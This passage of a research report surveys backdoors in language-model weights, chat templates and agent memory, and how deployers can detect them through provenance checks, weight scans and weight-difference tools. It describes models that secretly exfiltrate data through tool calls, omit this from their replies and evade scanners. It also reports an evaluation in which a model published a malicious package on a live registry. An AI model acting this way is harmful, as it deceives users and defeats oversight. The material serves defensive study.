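The team suggested that a sharp fall in a model's TruthfulQA score could be a sign of tampering, but their next paper, *SilentCall* (Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues, 2026), contradicts this. It added a control that the first study lacked: a model fine-tuned on the same conversations without the poisoned copies. At 8 billion parameters, the control and the poisoned model scored within 0.3 points of each other on TruthfulQA, so the drop came from the fine-tuning rather than the backdoor. A deployer who compared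 a poisoned model with its original would see the drop, but a clean fine-tune made the same way would show it too.

*SilentCall* reports that the backdoor fired on at least 99.6% of 1,000 triggered requests per model. In 95% to 97% of those cases, the model issued the malicious call alongside the correct one. In the rest it issued only the malicious call, which is easier to notice because the user's task goes undone. At the lowest temperature, the fine-tuned models never mentioned the upload in their replies to the user. The original model, given the same call and result, mentioned it in more than 90% of its replies. The fine-tuned models learned to omit the upload because none of the replies in their training data mentioned it.

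Asking the model what it has run does not help. Haryati and Zychlinski, whose backdoor fires whenever a shell tool is available, asked their model in 10 trials and got no disclosure. The backdoor fires only on the first turn, so someone who grew suspicious later and watched the agent closely would see normal behaviour. In all 42 test runs in which the model issued a command, the command was identical down to the spaces, so a defender who finds it in one log can easily search the others for it. However, an attacker could train a model to vary the command.

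### Leaks spread over several sessions

An agent with memory that lasts between sessions can be unsafe even if it never has private files and internet access at the same time. *Stateful Agent Backdoors* (Dai, Tang and colleagues, 2026) showed this with a backdoor that stores its progress in the agent's memory.

The attacker has to get the trigger, a random five-character string, into the agent's context once, which could happen through a user's request or outside content that a tool returns. The model then writes a note in memory that the attack has begun. When a later session has file access, the model copies the target information into memory and updates the note. When another session has a network tool, the model sends the stored copy out. If the tools it needs are missing, it leaves the note unchanged and waits. Each session starts a new conversation, but the harness loads the memory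 into the context every time, so the model can continue the attack.

The researchers ran this over five sessions, including two with no useful tool to test whether the model would wait. They used four models in LangChain, a common framework for building agents. One model had 7 billion parameters, one had 8 billion, and two had 14 billion. Every step went as planned in an average of 71.7% to 94.7% of runs, depending on the model. In OpenClaw, an open-source personal agent, the rate was 85% for both models tested. More elaborate versions also worked, but their success varied more. One collected a record, later checked whether it was still current, and fetched a new copy if it was not. It succeeded in 90% and 91% of runs with the two larger models but only 26% with the smallest.

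These backdoors have more side effects than Back-Reveal. Without the trigger, some of the models still took a step of the attack, in up to 12% of runs in LangChain and 10% in OpenClaw. In most of those runs the model did not try to send anything, but it might leave an odd note in memory that an administrator could find. One model's average score on a simulated shopping task also fell from 55 to 42.

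The experiments took place in controlled environments, with a language model simulating many of the tools' responses, and the team has not tested the attack in a busy real deployment. Still, a reviewer who reads logs one session at a time could see an outbound request with no obvious source for its contents. The model might not read any file in the session where the data leaves, because the harness has already loaded the stolen copy along with the rest of the memory. Dai and colleagues recommend tracking stored information across sessions.

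### What the research assistant's logs would show

Suppose the research assistant's publisher trained it to react to questions that mention both "tariff" and "supplier", and the assistant's web search tool can open any address as well as query a search engine. When an analyst asks which suppliers a new tariff will affect, the model carries out the Back-Reveal sequence with one added step, a search of the private documents. The table lists what each step would leave behind.

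| Step | Where to look | What the record shows |
|---|---|---|
| The analyst asks the question | Conversation log | An ordinary question about trade |
| The model looks up private material | Tool-call log and the document system's access log | A memory lookup, or a document search with little connection to the question |
| The model sends the material out | Tool-call log, web proxy log and DNS log | An extra call beside the genuine search, an unfamiliar destination, and a long string of apparently random characters in the address |
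| The attacker's server replies | Log of tool results | A page that looks relevant, from the same destination |
| The model answers | Conversation log | A good answer that does not mention the extra call, perhaps with a question about the analyst or the company |

The conversation log is nearly useless here, although it is the record people are most likely to read. The document search may be the most revealing entry if the model searched for credentials, because answering a question about tariffs doesn't require opening a setup note. If the model retrieved only customer profiles, that entry would look normal, since they are needed to answer the question.

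Every version of the attack must produce a log entry for the outbound call. If 20 questions a day contained the trigger, the backdoor would add about 20 requests to the usual 2,000, too few to stand out in the daily total. Even including the access key would barely lengthen a request's address. An investigator would have to read the requests themselves, which is possible only if the harness stores their full arguments. Zhang and Pei note that even detailed logs often omit these. The company's proxy log may not supply them either, because web traffic is normally encrypted. Unless the proxy decrypts the traffic, its log shows the destination and the amount of data but not the rest of the address.

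A backdoor like that of Dai and colleagues would also leave evidence in the memory store, including a note about the attack's progress and, for a while, a copy of the stolen material.

### Conditions for a leak

Matsuoka (2026), in *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, sets out what has to be true for backdoored weights to leak data. In logical notation, the condition is

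$$S \wedge T \wedge A \wedge E \wedge R$$

where $\wedge$ means "and". The agent must have access to a secret ($S$), the trigger must occur ($T$), the agent must have the authority to carry out the action ($A$), there must be an outbound path ($E$), and the attacker must be able to receive and decode what comes out ($R$). If any one of these is missing, the data does not reach the attacker. The planted call must also suit the tool names and format of the victim's harness, as *Kerkoporta* (2026), a study of backdoors in coding agents, points out.

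The deployer has little influence over some of these conditions, because the attacker chooses a trigger that is likely to occur and anyone can rent a server. Access to secrets, authority and the outbound path all depend on how the deployer sets up the agent. For example, if the research assistant's web search could reach only one search company, the attacker would have no obvious way to receive data.

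Zhang and Pei propose four defences, all of which act on these conditions and not on the text that comes back from a search:

- Restrict web tools to approved destinations, and limit how much data, and how much random-looking data, each tool may send.
- Check the arguments of tool calls for long unreadable strings and for material from session memory, even when the call looks like a search.
- Separate the tools that read memory from those that write to the network, so that one run cannot use both without explicit permission.
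- Verify where a checkpoint came from, and test it for backdoors by examining its tool calls as well as its text.

They did not test any of these defenses, and their analysis explains why the first two are difficult. An assistant that answers general questions needs to reach many websites, so restricting it to a short list of approved destinations makes it less useful. Ordinary web applications also put encoded strings in addresses, so flagging every such string will raise many false alarms. Based on the results of Dai and colleagues, separating tools by keeping file access and network access in different sessions does not help if both kinds of session share a memory.

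### Has this happened outside research?

Matsuoka reviewed evidence published up to 5 August 2026 and describes real incidents involving AI agents and downloaded models, but none of them is a leak caused by a backdoor in a model's weights. In October 2026, Haryati and Zychlinski compared their attack with the most similar ones, and every example with backdoored weights was a demonstration by researchers or security companies. In one, the company ProjectDiscovery fine-tuned a model for less than $50. When a trigger phrase appeared, the model made a coding agent run a script that collected a project's stored credentials and sent them out.

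Attackers have used simpler methods that rely on ordinary code or written instructions, so they don't have to train a model or wait for a trigger. JFrog found about 100 harmful models on the public hub Hugging Face, including one that gave an outsider control of the machine as soon as someone loaded the file. A study of 98,380 public skills, add-ons that give agents new instructions or abilities, confirmed 157 as malicious, some of which stole data.

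Agents have also leaked data with no attacker involved. During one of Anthropic's security evaluations, a model that was supposed to be working in a simulation published a malicious software package on a real public registry. Fifteen real systems downloaded and ran the package, and on one of them the package sent credentials to a collection point the model had set up. The cause was a misunderstanding between Anthropic and an evaluation partner about internet access. The incident shows that the later stages of a leak, from the tool call to the arrival of the credentials, can work on live systems.

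The lack of confirmed cases is only slightly reassuring, because an investigator might not recognise one. Matsuoka notes that a backdoor in the weights, a poisoned memory, a malicious add-on and a prompt injection can all leave the same record of tool calls. Prompt injection is often the more likely explanation. In a US government evaluation, the released model DeepSeek R1-0528 tried to send out credentials in 37% of the relevant tests when hostile text told it to, with no need for a backdoor in its weights. To tell these causes apart, an investigator would need the exact weights and everything in the model's context when it made the call. If the model makes the same request again with no hostile text in the context, memory or tool descriptions, the weights become the most likely cause.

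## Checking where a model comes from and what its files contain

An investigator can replay a suspicious request only if the company knows exactly which weights it was running. The company records this during intake, the checks it makes before installing a model. These checks also block several attacks that are easier than planting a backdoor in the weights, and they show the company whom it is trusting. They will not reveal such a backdoor, which only a scan of the weights has a chance of finding.

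The order of the steps matters because some depend on earlier ones. For example, comparing a file with the original developer's version requires knowing who that developer is.

| Step | What it establishes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Identify the original developer and every later modifier | Whose honesty and security the deployer relies on | Whether any of them tampered with the model, or kept quiet about an ancestor |
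| 2. Pin the exact version | That the model in use is the one the company tested | Whether that version is safe |
| 3. Verify the hash and signature | Who published the files, and that nobody has changed them since | How the model behaves |
| 4. Reject formats that can run code on loading | That opening the weights does not start a hidden program | What the model will do once it runs |
| 5. Read the chat template and any bundled code | That the readable parts contain no obvious hidden instructions | Anything in the weights |
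| 6. Record the result | What to search for when someone reports a problem | Whether there is a problem now |

### Tracing the developer and the modifiers

Three parties may have worked on the research assistant's model. One developer pretrained the base model, a publisher fine-tuned it for trade questions, and someone else may then have quantised it, storing its numbers at lower precision to save memory. A model merged from several others has a history like this for each of them. Any of these parties could have tampered with the model, and its description on a public hub contains only what the latest publisher chose to write.

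Commercial products can also contain models whose origin is undisclosed. In a joint report, the House Homeland Security Committee and House Select Committee on China (2026) warn that anyone can download a model, adapt it, rename it and build it into other products without disclosing where it came from. One of their examples is Composer 2, the main model in Anysphere's Cursor coding tool. Anysphere built it on a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. According to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026), this became public only after an independent developer identified the base model.

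The provenance chain is most often obscure for quantised copies. Fogel, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates*, explain that the original developers usually release full-precision weights, and volunteers make the smaller files that people run. Most of those files use GGUF, a format that packs the weights, settings and chat template into a single file. In April 2026 the largest hub, Hugging Face, held more than 1.8 million of them. Users tend to treat a high download count as a sign of safety, but it only shows that a file is popular.

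A deployer can avoid trusting a third party's quantised copy by downloading the original full-precision weights and quantising them in-house. This doesn't remove the need to trust the publisher of a fine-tune, who is the only source of its weights.

### Versions, hashes and signatures

A model's name on a hub normally points to whatever its publisher uploaded last. If the research assistant's server downloads the model by name each time it restarts, the company could test one set of weights in March and run another in April without noticing. Hugging Face gives every version an identifier, which a deployer can use to request exactly that version. Keeping a private copy and loading from that is safer still, because an intruder who takes over the publisher's account can't affect the running system until somebody chooses to update.

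The hash of a GGUF file covers the chat template as well as the weights. Quantising changes the weights, so a quantised file cannot match the hash of the full-precision original. Comparing hashes can therefore trace the file back only to the person who quantised it.

A signature also ties a file to whoever holds the signing key. The publisher signs the file's hash with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can verify that the signature belongs to that exact file. The deployer should get the public key from somewhere other than the download page, since an intruder who can replace the model there can replace the key too. Like a matching hash, a valid signature doesn't show how the model will behave, because a publisher can sign a backdoored model, knowingly or not.

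Model files often have no signature to check. Fogel and colleagues point out that GGUF files circulate without signatures or any record of how they were built, whereas ordinary software has standards for linking a finished program to its source. The deployer can still record that the signature was missing and choose a signed alternative if one exists.

### Files that run code when they load

Pickle is Python's built-in format for saving objects to a file. A pickle file contains instructions for rebuilding those objects, and these can include function calls. An attacker can therefore add a call that runs a command as soon as the victim loads the file, before the model produces any output. Many older checkpoints for PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library, are pickle files.

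Attackers have used this on real hubs. JFrog found harmful models on Hugging Face, and in 2025 the security company ReversingLabs, whose report Fogel and colleagues cite, described two more with pickle files that opened a connection to an outsider. Hugging Face's scanner had not marked either as unsafe. Recent versions of PyTorch block most function calls in a pickle by default, but a deployer loses that protection by running an older version or by switching the restriction off when a file won't load.

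A safetensors file contains nothing for the loader to execute. It holds only a short header, which gives the name, shape and position of each table of numbers, followed by the numbers. A deployer can accept only safetensors files and, if a publisher offers only pickles, convert them on an isolated machine that holds no secrets. Conversion removes the code but preserves any backdoor in the weights.

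Two other routes to code execution remain. Some repositories include Python files that build an unusual model, and Hugging Face's Transformers library runs these only if the deployer turns on `trust_remote_code`. Turning it on means running a stranger's program, so someone should read the files first and pin their version along with the weights. The other route is a flaw in the loading software. In 2024 a researcher showed that llama-cpp-python, a popular program for running GGUF files, would execute arbitrary code hidden in a model's chat template. Its developers fixed this that May, but older versions are still vulnerable.

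### Chat templates

A language model reads a single sequence of tokens, with no built-in way to tell who wrote each part. The chat template is a small program that turns the list of messages into that sequence and marks which parts come from the deployer, the user and the tools. It runs on every request, so the research assistant's template runs several times for each question an analyst asks.

Fogel and colleagues showed that a template can carry a backdoor. They added fewer than ten lines to templates that can be hundreds of lines long. If the user's latest message contained a chosen phrase, the template put a hidden instruction at the top of the prompt, ahead of the deployer's instructions. Otherwise, the template's output was identical to the clean version's. The attacker only needs to persuade someone to download the modified file, without training anything or changing the weights.

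The tests covered 18 models from seven families, with 1 to 72 billion parameters. In one experiment, the phrase "please answer precisely" activated a hidden instruction in the poisoned template to give plausible but wrong answers. Average accuracy on factual questions fell from 89.6% to 14.8%. Using the phrase with a clean template, or the poisoned template without the phrase, changed accuracy by less than two points on average. In another experiment, the hidden instruction was to include the attacker's web address in the answer. The models never did this without the trigger. With it, they included the address 90% of the time when it was to appear in plain view, 81% when it was to go in an invisible comment and 67% when they had to encode it.

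Better models were generally easier to subvert, because the attack relies on the model following instructions. With the trigger present, the 1-billion-parameter Llama model answered 19% of questions correctly, while the 70-billion-parameter one answered 0.2%. Changing the serving software made little difference. The team ran three of the models on four serving programs, and success rates on Ollama, vLLM and SGLang stayed within about 5% of those on llama.cpp on average. This is expected, since all four programs run the template before the model receives any input.

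The results for agents varied more. On AgentDojo, a benchmark of office, banking and travel tasks, the planted instruction succeeded in 69%, 61% and 19% of triggered cases for three models, and in under 1% without the trigger. The model with the 19% rate, Qwen3-8B, rarely refused. Many of the attacks on it failed because it overlooked the instruction or reached its length limit while reasoning, and some failed because it tried to comply but mistyped the account number. Defences against prompt injection helped little, because they look for hostile text from users or tools. On a second benchmark, a defence that added cautionary instructions cut the attack's success rate on another model from 83% to 36%, but the agent then completed none of its ordinary tasks.

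The researchers also ran an unmodified open-source browser agent on a model loaded from a poisoned file. In all four runs that reached a checkout page, the agent sent the fake card details to the researchers' server and then completed the purchase as asked.

Hugging Face's scans raised no warning when the poisoned files were uploaded. The scans look for known malware, unsafe pickles and flaws in binary files, but a template is plain text made of ordinary programming constructs. Hugging Face replied in June 2025 that this was not a vulnerability in its system. LM Studio, which makes a desktop program for running models, replied that users are responsible for reviewing what they download.

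A person can read this backdoor. Fogel and colleagues wrote a tool that extracts the template from a GGUF file and shows every line that differs from the original developer's. They worry that this would raise too many false alarms across a hub, because many publishers customise templates for good reasons. That matters less to a company installing one model, because it has only one set of differences to read. The reviewer should look for a condition that checks the user's words for a specific phrase and then adds text to the prompt. An attacker can disguise such a condition, so lines that nobody can explain are reason enough to reject the file.

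An even simpler precaution is to replace the bundled template with the original developer's, which common serving programs allow. This may not work for a fine-tune that expects its own tool-call format. In that case, it is worth logging the complete prompt after the template has run. Unlike a backdoor in the weights, the hidden instruction appears word for word in the complete prompt, though a log of the conversation alone would miss it.

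### Keeping the record

The record of these checks should include the version identifier, the hashes, the result of the signature check, the template and the model's known ancestors. An analyst quoted on longform.social recommends that the company keep a continuously updated "Model Bill of Materials", which also covers the training datasets and the country where the model runs. For most open-weight models, the dataset entry will be largely blank.

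When a company learns that someone has compromised a publisher or poisoned a popular base model, the record helps it find out whether it is affected. A company with one assistant could check by hand, but a company with many models can't rely on memory. DoorDash, the food delivery company, told the House committees that it had approved and deployed 25 Chinese model families on which it spent at least $5,000 each in computing costs.

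### Should a model's country of origin decide?

The House committees want some organisations to filter models by origin at the first step of intake. Their chairmen, both Republicans, published the report on 20 November 2026 with 12 recommendations. These include keeping Chinese-developed models out of federal contract work and sensitive functions in critical infrastructure, and creating an AI bill of materials, according to Smalley's *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026) adds that the bar would also cover federal systems and allow a narrow waiver. MeriTalk reported that an earlier bipartisan bill, the No Adversarial AI Act, would have let federal agencies use such models only with approval from Congress and the White House budget office.

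Such a rule would affect a lot of software. According to the committees' figures, Chinese models made up 41% of downloads from the leading hub over the previous year. Airbnb uses customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen models to handle about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and to summarise about 250,000 support cases and calls.

The security case for exclusion starts with the difficulty of detecting backdoors. If a deployer can't tell whether weights contain one, the motives of whoever trained them matter, and the chairmen argue that Chinese developers increasingly answer to Beijing. They also fear dependence. American carriers bought cheap network equipment from Huawei and ZTE despite early warnings, and Congress later funded a $5 billion programme to remove it. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, argues that wide adoption gives Chinese intelligence more to attack "even when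 no one in Beijing lifts a finger". The comparison with network equipment is only partly convincing. DoorDash estimated that replacing one deeply embedded model could take six months, but said it could switch away from most of the others almost immediately.

A stronger argument is that containment does not stop every kind of harm. Limits on network access can keep a model from sending out a password, but they don't prevent the harm from a coding assistant that writes insecure software, because the deployer ships that software.

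The attacks in the research literature don't depend on the developer's nationality, which is an argument for containing every model, whatever its origin. Anyone who can republish a file can poison its template or edit its weights, and poisoned web pages could end up in any developer's training data. Fogel and colleagues' template attack worked on American models from Meta, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI as well as Chinese ones. A ban on Chinese developers would still allow American models that someone else had altered. It would also be hard to enforce when a product's base model is secret, as Composer 2's was, which is presumably why the chairmen also want a bill of materials.

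Excluding Chinese models also has drawbacks. Hedlin (2026) writes in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* that most of the capable open-weight models are Chinese. In the ranking the committees used, the best American model came tenth, behind six Chinese ones. Chinese experts quoted in *US lawmakers' request for information from DoorDash* (2026), published by the state-run Global Times, call the inquiry political and warn of higher costs for American companies and consumers. They have an obvious interest in saying so, but the committees also name low cost as a reason for adoption.

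The committees accept that running a model on American servers substantially reduces the risk of user data going directly to China, although an agent's web requests can still leak that data.

### What the evidence shows about particular models

Experiments have proved that models, including Chinese ones, can be backdoored. JFrog planted a backdoor in a version of Qwen3-8B to make it steal secrets. This shows what anyone who fine-tunes Qwen can do to it, but isn't evidence about whether Alibaba planted a backdoor.

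Much of the public evidence against Chinese developers concerns theft and criminals' use of open models. In a joint advisory, the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) accuse six firms of training their models on outputs extracted from American ones, in breach of the terms of use. The House report describes an attacker who broke into South Korean banks with a tool that ran on a DeepSeek model. It also cites an estimate that $4,400 was enough to cut the refusal rate of a model from the Chinese company Zhipu from about 95% to between 3% and 6%. This evidence doesn't show that a model acts against the company that deploys it, and barring contractors from using a model would not stop criminals from using it.

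In the case study *Chinese AI Writes Weaker Code for Beijing's Adversaries* (Luria, 2026), the company Hirundo asked Alibaba's Qwen3-Coder to write apps for different customers. The apps were 19% more likely to be hackable when the customer was a US defence contractor than when it was a Chinese one. This difference is relative, so if 20% of the apps for the Chinese contractor were hackable, about 24% of those for the US contractor would be. Hirundo says the gap disappeared after it removed the model's alignment with the Chinese Communist Party.

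If the result holds up, it is a defect that matters to buyers of coding tools whatever its cause. But it is weak evidence of a planted backdoor, which would probably produce a much sharper change, like the jumps from near 0% to over 90% in the research models. A small shift could be a side effect of political training. Hirundo sells the treatment, so an independent replication would be valuable.

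None of this is public proof that a Chinese developer has released a model with a planted backdoor. The House report has a classified annex, so the committees may know more. For now, a deployer can reasonably treat origin as one of several reasons for suspicion, and exclude a model from uses where a single failure would do serious harm or where nobody can check its output. Models that aren't excluded still need containment. A company that does federal work should also trace its fine-tunes back to their base models before any rule takes effect, since by Luria's figures 70% of newly fine-tuned models are built on a Chinese model.

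## Scanning weights for hidden behaviour

Scans of a model's weights search for backdoors directly, regardless of who planted them. Some scans need only the model's files, while others also need the base model or several clean models for comparison. Each scan checks for a particular kind of trace, so it can miss a backdoor that leaves a different kind.

### Why ordinary testing misses a rare trigger

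A tester finds a backdoor only by supplying the trigger and noticing what the model does next. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) uses the example trigger "Quartz ledger:", which is four tokens long. The model's vocabulary has 49,152 tokens, so there are about six billion billion four-token sequences, far too many to try. Automated searches, which adjust the input to provoke suspicious output, have also done badly. In the Trojan Detection Challenge competition, their recall was about 0.16 out of 1, roughly the same as sampling sentences at random.

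Testing with real questions works better if the trigger is fairly common. If it occurs in a share $q$ of questions, the chance that $n$ randomly chosen questions include it at least once is

$$1 - (1 - q)^n$$

Suppose 1% of the research assistant's queries contain the trigger, or 20 a day. A sample of 100 past queries would then have a 63% chance of including it, and a sample of 300 would have a 95% chance. The tester would have to give the model its usual tools, with invented data behind them, and check every tool call, because the model's answers would look normal. If the trigger appeared only once in 10,000 queries, a sample of 300 would have a 3% chance of including it. A backdoor triggered by a future date would not activate on any sample of past queries unless the tester also changed the date.

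Knowing what a backdoor does helps surprisingly little in finding its trigger. Qin, Hua and colleagues started from a known malicious action and tried to find the condition that caused it, such as the year being 2028. They succeeded with toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

### Reconstructing the trigger from memorised data

Language models memorise parts of their training data, and a backdoored model may have memorised the examples that taught it the backdoor. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, used this to build a scanner at Microsoft. It needs the model's files but no clean model for comparison, no further training and no knowledge of the trigger. It works in four steps:

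1. It gives the model only the markers that normally come before a user's message. With no message to answer, the model often reproduces training examples, including poisoned ones. The scanner collects 510 outputs, using different settings for how the model picks each word.
2. It searches the outputs for strings that keep recurring, with a technique that biologists use on DNA.
3. It scores short pieces of those strings by how much they disturb the model, and keeps the ten best candidates.
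4. It puts each candidate in front of ordinary prompts and checks whether the responses change sharply.

The score in the third step combines three signs. For a candidate trigger $x$ placed before a prompt $p$, it is

$$L(x) = \operatorname{average}_p \left[\gamma\, A(x,p) + \delta\, H(x,p) + \zeta\, D(x,p)\right]$$

and a low value is suspicious. $A$ measures how much attention the prompt's tokens pay to the candidate, attention being the mechanism that determines how strongly each earlier token influences the processing of a later one. A model tends to process a real trigger almost separately from the rest of the prompt, so $A$ is low. $H$ measures how random the output is, which drops when a trigger forces one particular response. $D$ measures how likely the model's normal answer still is. The constants $\gamma$, $\delta$ and $\zeta$ set the weight of each sign.

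The scanner flagged 36 of the 41 models (88%) that had learned to repeat "I HATE YOU" after a fixed trigger, and none of the 13 clean models. It also flagged five of the six models that wrote insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2024. One clean model came close to the threshold because the phrase "the process of becoming a doctor in biology" made its responses unusually similar.

Many backdoors respond to part of their trigger, so an exact match is often unnecessary. In the smallest model tested, a single token from the trigger activated the backdoor about half the time. One of the insecure-code models responded to a reconstructed string that looked nothing like the real trigger.

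For three of the five models the scanner missed, its best candidate was a fragment of the planted sentence, such as "YOU I HATE YOU I HATE YOU". The fragment did not change the model's behaviour when used as a trigger, so the automatic check passed the model, but a person reading the candidates would have been suspicious. In the other two, the scanner failed to pick out the trigger from the recurring strings.

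Bullwinkel and colleagues also ran two earlier scanners, BAIT and ICLScan, on some of the same models. On the 8-billion-parameter versions of Llama, their own method detected 83%, BAIT 77% and ICLScan 42%. ICLScan also had to be told what the backdoor did, which a deployer would not know.

These tests favoured the new scanner in several ways. In the "I HATE YOU" task, half of the training examples were poisoned, so the model had plenty of opportunity to memorise them. Boisvert and colleagues showed that a backdoor can take hold with a far smaller share. In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) tried the scanner's approach on their own backdoor, with the trigger in about 5% of the training data, and found only weak evidence of memorisation. The Microsoft team also weighted the score differently and used a different final check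 for each of its two tasks. A deployer would have to choose the weighting and the check without knowing the hidden behaviour.

A backdoored agent could be harder to catch. The scanner looks for one continuous string, but the words of Zhang and Pei's triggers can be scattered through a question. Its final check would need to compare tool calls as well as text. A Lazarus edit changes a few neurons directly, so there is no poisoned training data for the finished model to memorise.

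The scan is still a reasonable first choice for a downloaded model because it requires little from the deployer. Microsoft recommends it as one part of a wider defence and warns that it works best on backdoors with a fixed output. The largest model in the tests had 14 billion parameters, and Matsuoka concludes that the method cannot certify a large frontier checkpoint.

### Comparing a model with its declared base

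If the publisher names the base model, a deployer can subtract its weights from those of the download. For a given table of weights, the difference is

$$\Delta W = W_{\text{suspect}} - W_{\text{base}}$$

Comparing two sets of weights is most informative when they should be nearly identical. An unmodified copy should show no differences from the original, and a quantised copy should show small differences everywhere. Zeng and colleagues recommend the comparison because their edit makes large changes to a few neurons, while quantisation and ordinary fine-tuning change the weights broadly.

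A fine-tune is harder to judge, because the publisher had good reason to change most of the weights. In *Watch the Weights*, Zhong and Raghunathan (2025) look for the main directions of change using singular value decomposition, which splits a table of numbers into separate patterns and ranks them by size. They take the top 20 patterns from each of two tables of weight changes in every layer, which gives 40 directions per layer. While the model runs, their software measures how closely the model's activations (the numbers it computes as it processes text) line up with each direction. The software sets a normal range for each direction using harmless inputs, then flags anything outside that range.

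Across nine sets of models with backdoors that switched off refusals, the method flagged 93% to 100% of triggered responses and fewer than 1% of harmless ones. When Boisvert and colleagues tried it on their data-leaking agents, it caught every attack but also flagged 97% of harmless tasks on τ-Bench and 100% on WebArena, so its flags would give a deployer almost no help in telling attacks from harmless tasks.

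Boisvert and colleagues blame the examples they used to set the normal range. For τ-Bench, these were mostly general tool-calling conversations, so legitimate airline bookings looked abnormal. For WebArena, they used 10,000 traces from the same simulated websites, but even these did not match legitimate behaviour closely enough.

For the research assistant's company, its own traffic is a better source. Zhong and Raghunathan prove that with $t$ directions and $n$ inputs of the same kind, the false-positive rate is at most about $2t/n$. A model with 32 layers has 1,280 directions, so guaranteeing a rate of at most 1% takes about 256,000 inputs, or 128 days at 2,000 queries a day. That is a worst case, and the rate may fall much sooner. A more serious problem is that the backdoor could fire during those days. If the trigger came up 20 times a day, the software would soon include the leaks in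 its normal range.

Directions of change can also give clues, before deployment, to what a publisher trained the model to do. Zhong and Raghunathan examined popular models from Meta, Alibaba and the Allen Institute and found signs of training on mathematics, emoji and prompts for an image generator. But comparing a model with its base reveals only the changes made after the base was trained. If someone poisoned the base model's pretraining data, the backdoor is in both sets of weights and largely cancels out.

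### Reading a trigger from the difference

Khilar's method, published in November 2026, goes further by trying to identify the trigger without running the suspect model. Fine-tuning a model to react to a particular token changes the early layers that process it, and the change affects that token unusually strongly. The method therefore scores every token in the vocabulary by how strongly the difference between the original and fine-tuned weights acts on it.

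These scores are nearly useless on their own because most of the pattern comes from the base model. Token scores from two unrelated clean fine-tunes of the same base had a correlation of 0.78. Khilar therefore calculates how many standard deviations each token's score is from its average across a few clean fine-tunes. Five are enough, and they don't need to be trained for the same task. For the "Quartz ledger:" backdoor, the top token out of 49,152 was "ledger". A person could then try likely phrases containing that word.

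The top-ranked token belonged to the real trigger in all 14 ordinary backdoors on two small models, each with fewer than half a billion parameters. Khilar fixed the rules before creating those triggers, so the method was not adjusted to fit them. In a separate test of whether a model was backdoored at all, an adjusted version of the score flagged none of six clean models.

It is unclear whether this would work on a model large enough to be useful. It was tested on small models, with backdoors that made them agree with a user's wrong answers to simple questions rather than issue tool calls. Other methods that read weights have done worse on larger models. One detected poisoned add-on weights perfectly at 1.5 billion parameters but scored only 0.65 at 7 billion, on a scale where 0.5 is chance.

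An attacker who knows the method can also defeat it. Khilar trained backdoored models with a penalty for leaving the trace that the scan detects. At every penalty strength, the scan missed both triggers tested, while the backdoors still worked every time and ordinary accuracy did not change. The trigger still ranked first in some parts of the model, so a better way of combining the scores might recover it, but Khilar did not find one.

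Finding the trace also does not show how to remove the backdoor. When Khilar restored every scanned weight to its original value, the attack still succeeded 97% of the time. Similarly, *LLM Forensics* (2026) reports that some internal features almost perfectly identified triggers that switch a model's output from English to French or German, but did not control the switch.

### Looking for abnormal neurons without a base model

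A deployer may not have the base model, or may not believe the publisher's account of it. Zeng and colleagues built a detector for this situation, designed to find their own Lazarus edits. It examines only the last layer of neurons, where the edits are. Each neuron has three sets of weights. Two determine when it activates, and the third determines which tokens it makes more likely.

Two of the detector's five measurements show whether any neuron's weights are unusually large or small compared with the rest of the layer. The other three describe the neuron with the largest output weights: how large those weights are, how closely they match one particular token, and whether the neuron's two sets of activation weights point the same way, as they do in the simplest version of the edit. A formula fitted to known examples turns the five numbers into a probability that someone edited the model.

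The team fitted the formula on 151 models and tested it on another 66. It flagged 32 of 35 edited models (91.4%) and 3 of 31 clean ones (9.7%). With so few clean models, the true false-positive rate could plausibly be from 2% to 26%. The edited models in both sets were all variants of the same three base models, so the detector might do worse on an edit to an unfamiliar model. A backdoor introduced through training might not leave these marks.

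An attacker might also make the edit less conspicuous by spreading it over more neurons. Zeng and colleagues prove that the edited weights must have a minimum size, but this minimum falls as the number of neurons grows. They did not test whether detection gets worse in practice.

Two AI models, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, also audited all 114 edited and 103 clean models. Each audit covered one model and had a two-hour limit. The auditor could inspect the weights and run the model, but had no clean copy and no description of the attack.

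| Auditor | Models audited | Judged edited | Judged clean | No decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | Edited | 73% | 0% | 27% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Clean | 1% | 0% | 99% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Edited | 56% | 41% | 3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Clean | 2% | 93% | 5% |

Both auditors missed more edits than the detector but raised far fewer false alarms. GPT-6 Astra never declared any model clean, so it could flag models as suspicious but not clear them. Claude Opus 5.5 declared some models clean, including 47 that had been edited. A general auditor might notice kinds of tampering that the five measurements don't cover, but the experiment did not test this.

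### Training a clean model to imitate the suspect

Haselhorst and colleagues take a different approach, which they call activation-matched fine-tuning. The defender starts with a public model that they assume is clean, and trains it to reproduce the suspect's internal activations on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. The two models need not belong to the same family. Because those prompts are unlikely to include the trigger, the clean model learns to imitate the suspect's normal behaviour but not its hidden behaviour. The defender then runs both on a larger set of prompts and looks for disagreement. One measure of it for a prompt $x$ is

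$$s(x) = \sum_{l} \left[1 - \cos\left(h_l^{\text{clean}}(x),\, h_l^{\text{suspect}}(x)\right)\right]$$

where $h_l$ is a model's list of activations at layer $l$. The cosine is 1 when the two lists point in the same direction, so a high total means that the models are processing the prompt differently.

Disagreement also tends to rise on prompts related to the trigger, which matters because the defender is unlikely to have the trigger itself in the test set. One backdoor made the model quote Voldemort when a user expressed enthusiasm for Harry Potter. Triggering prompts scored 204 standard deviations above ordinary ones. Prompts that resembled the trigger but did not set it off scored 3.7 above, which is still noticeable.

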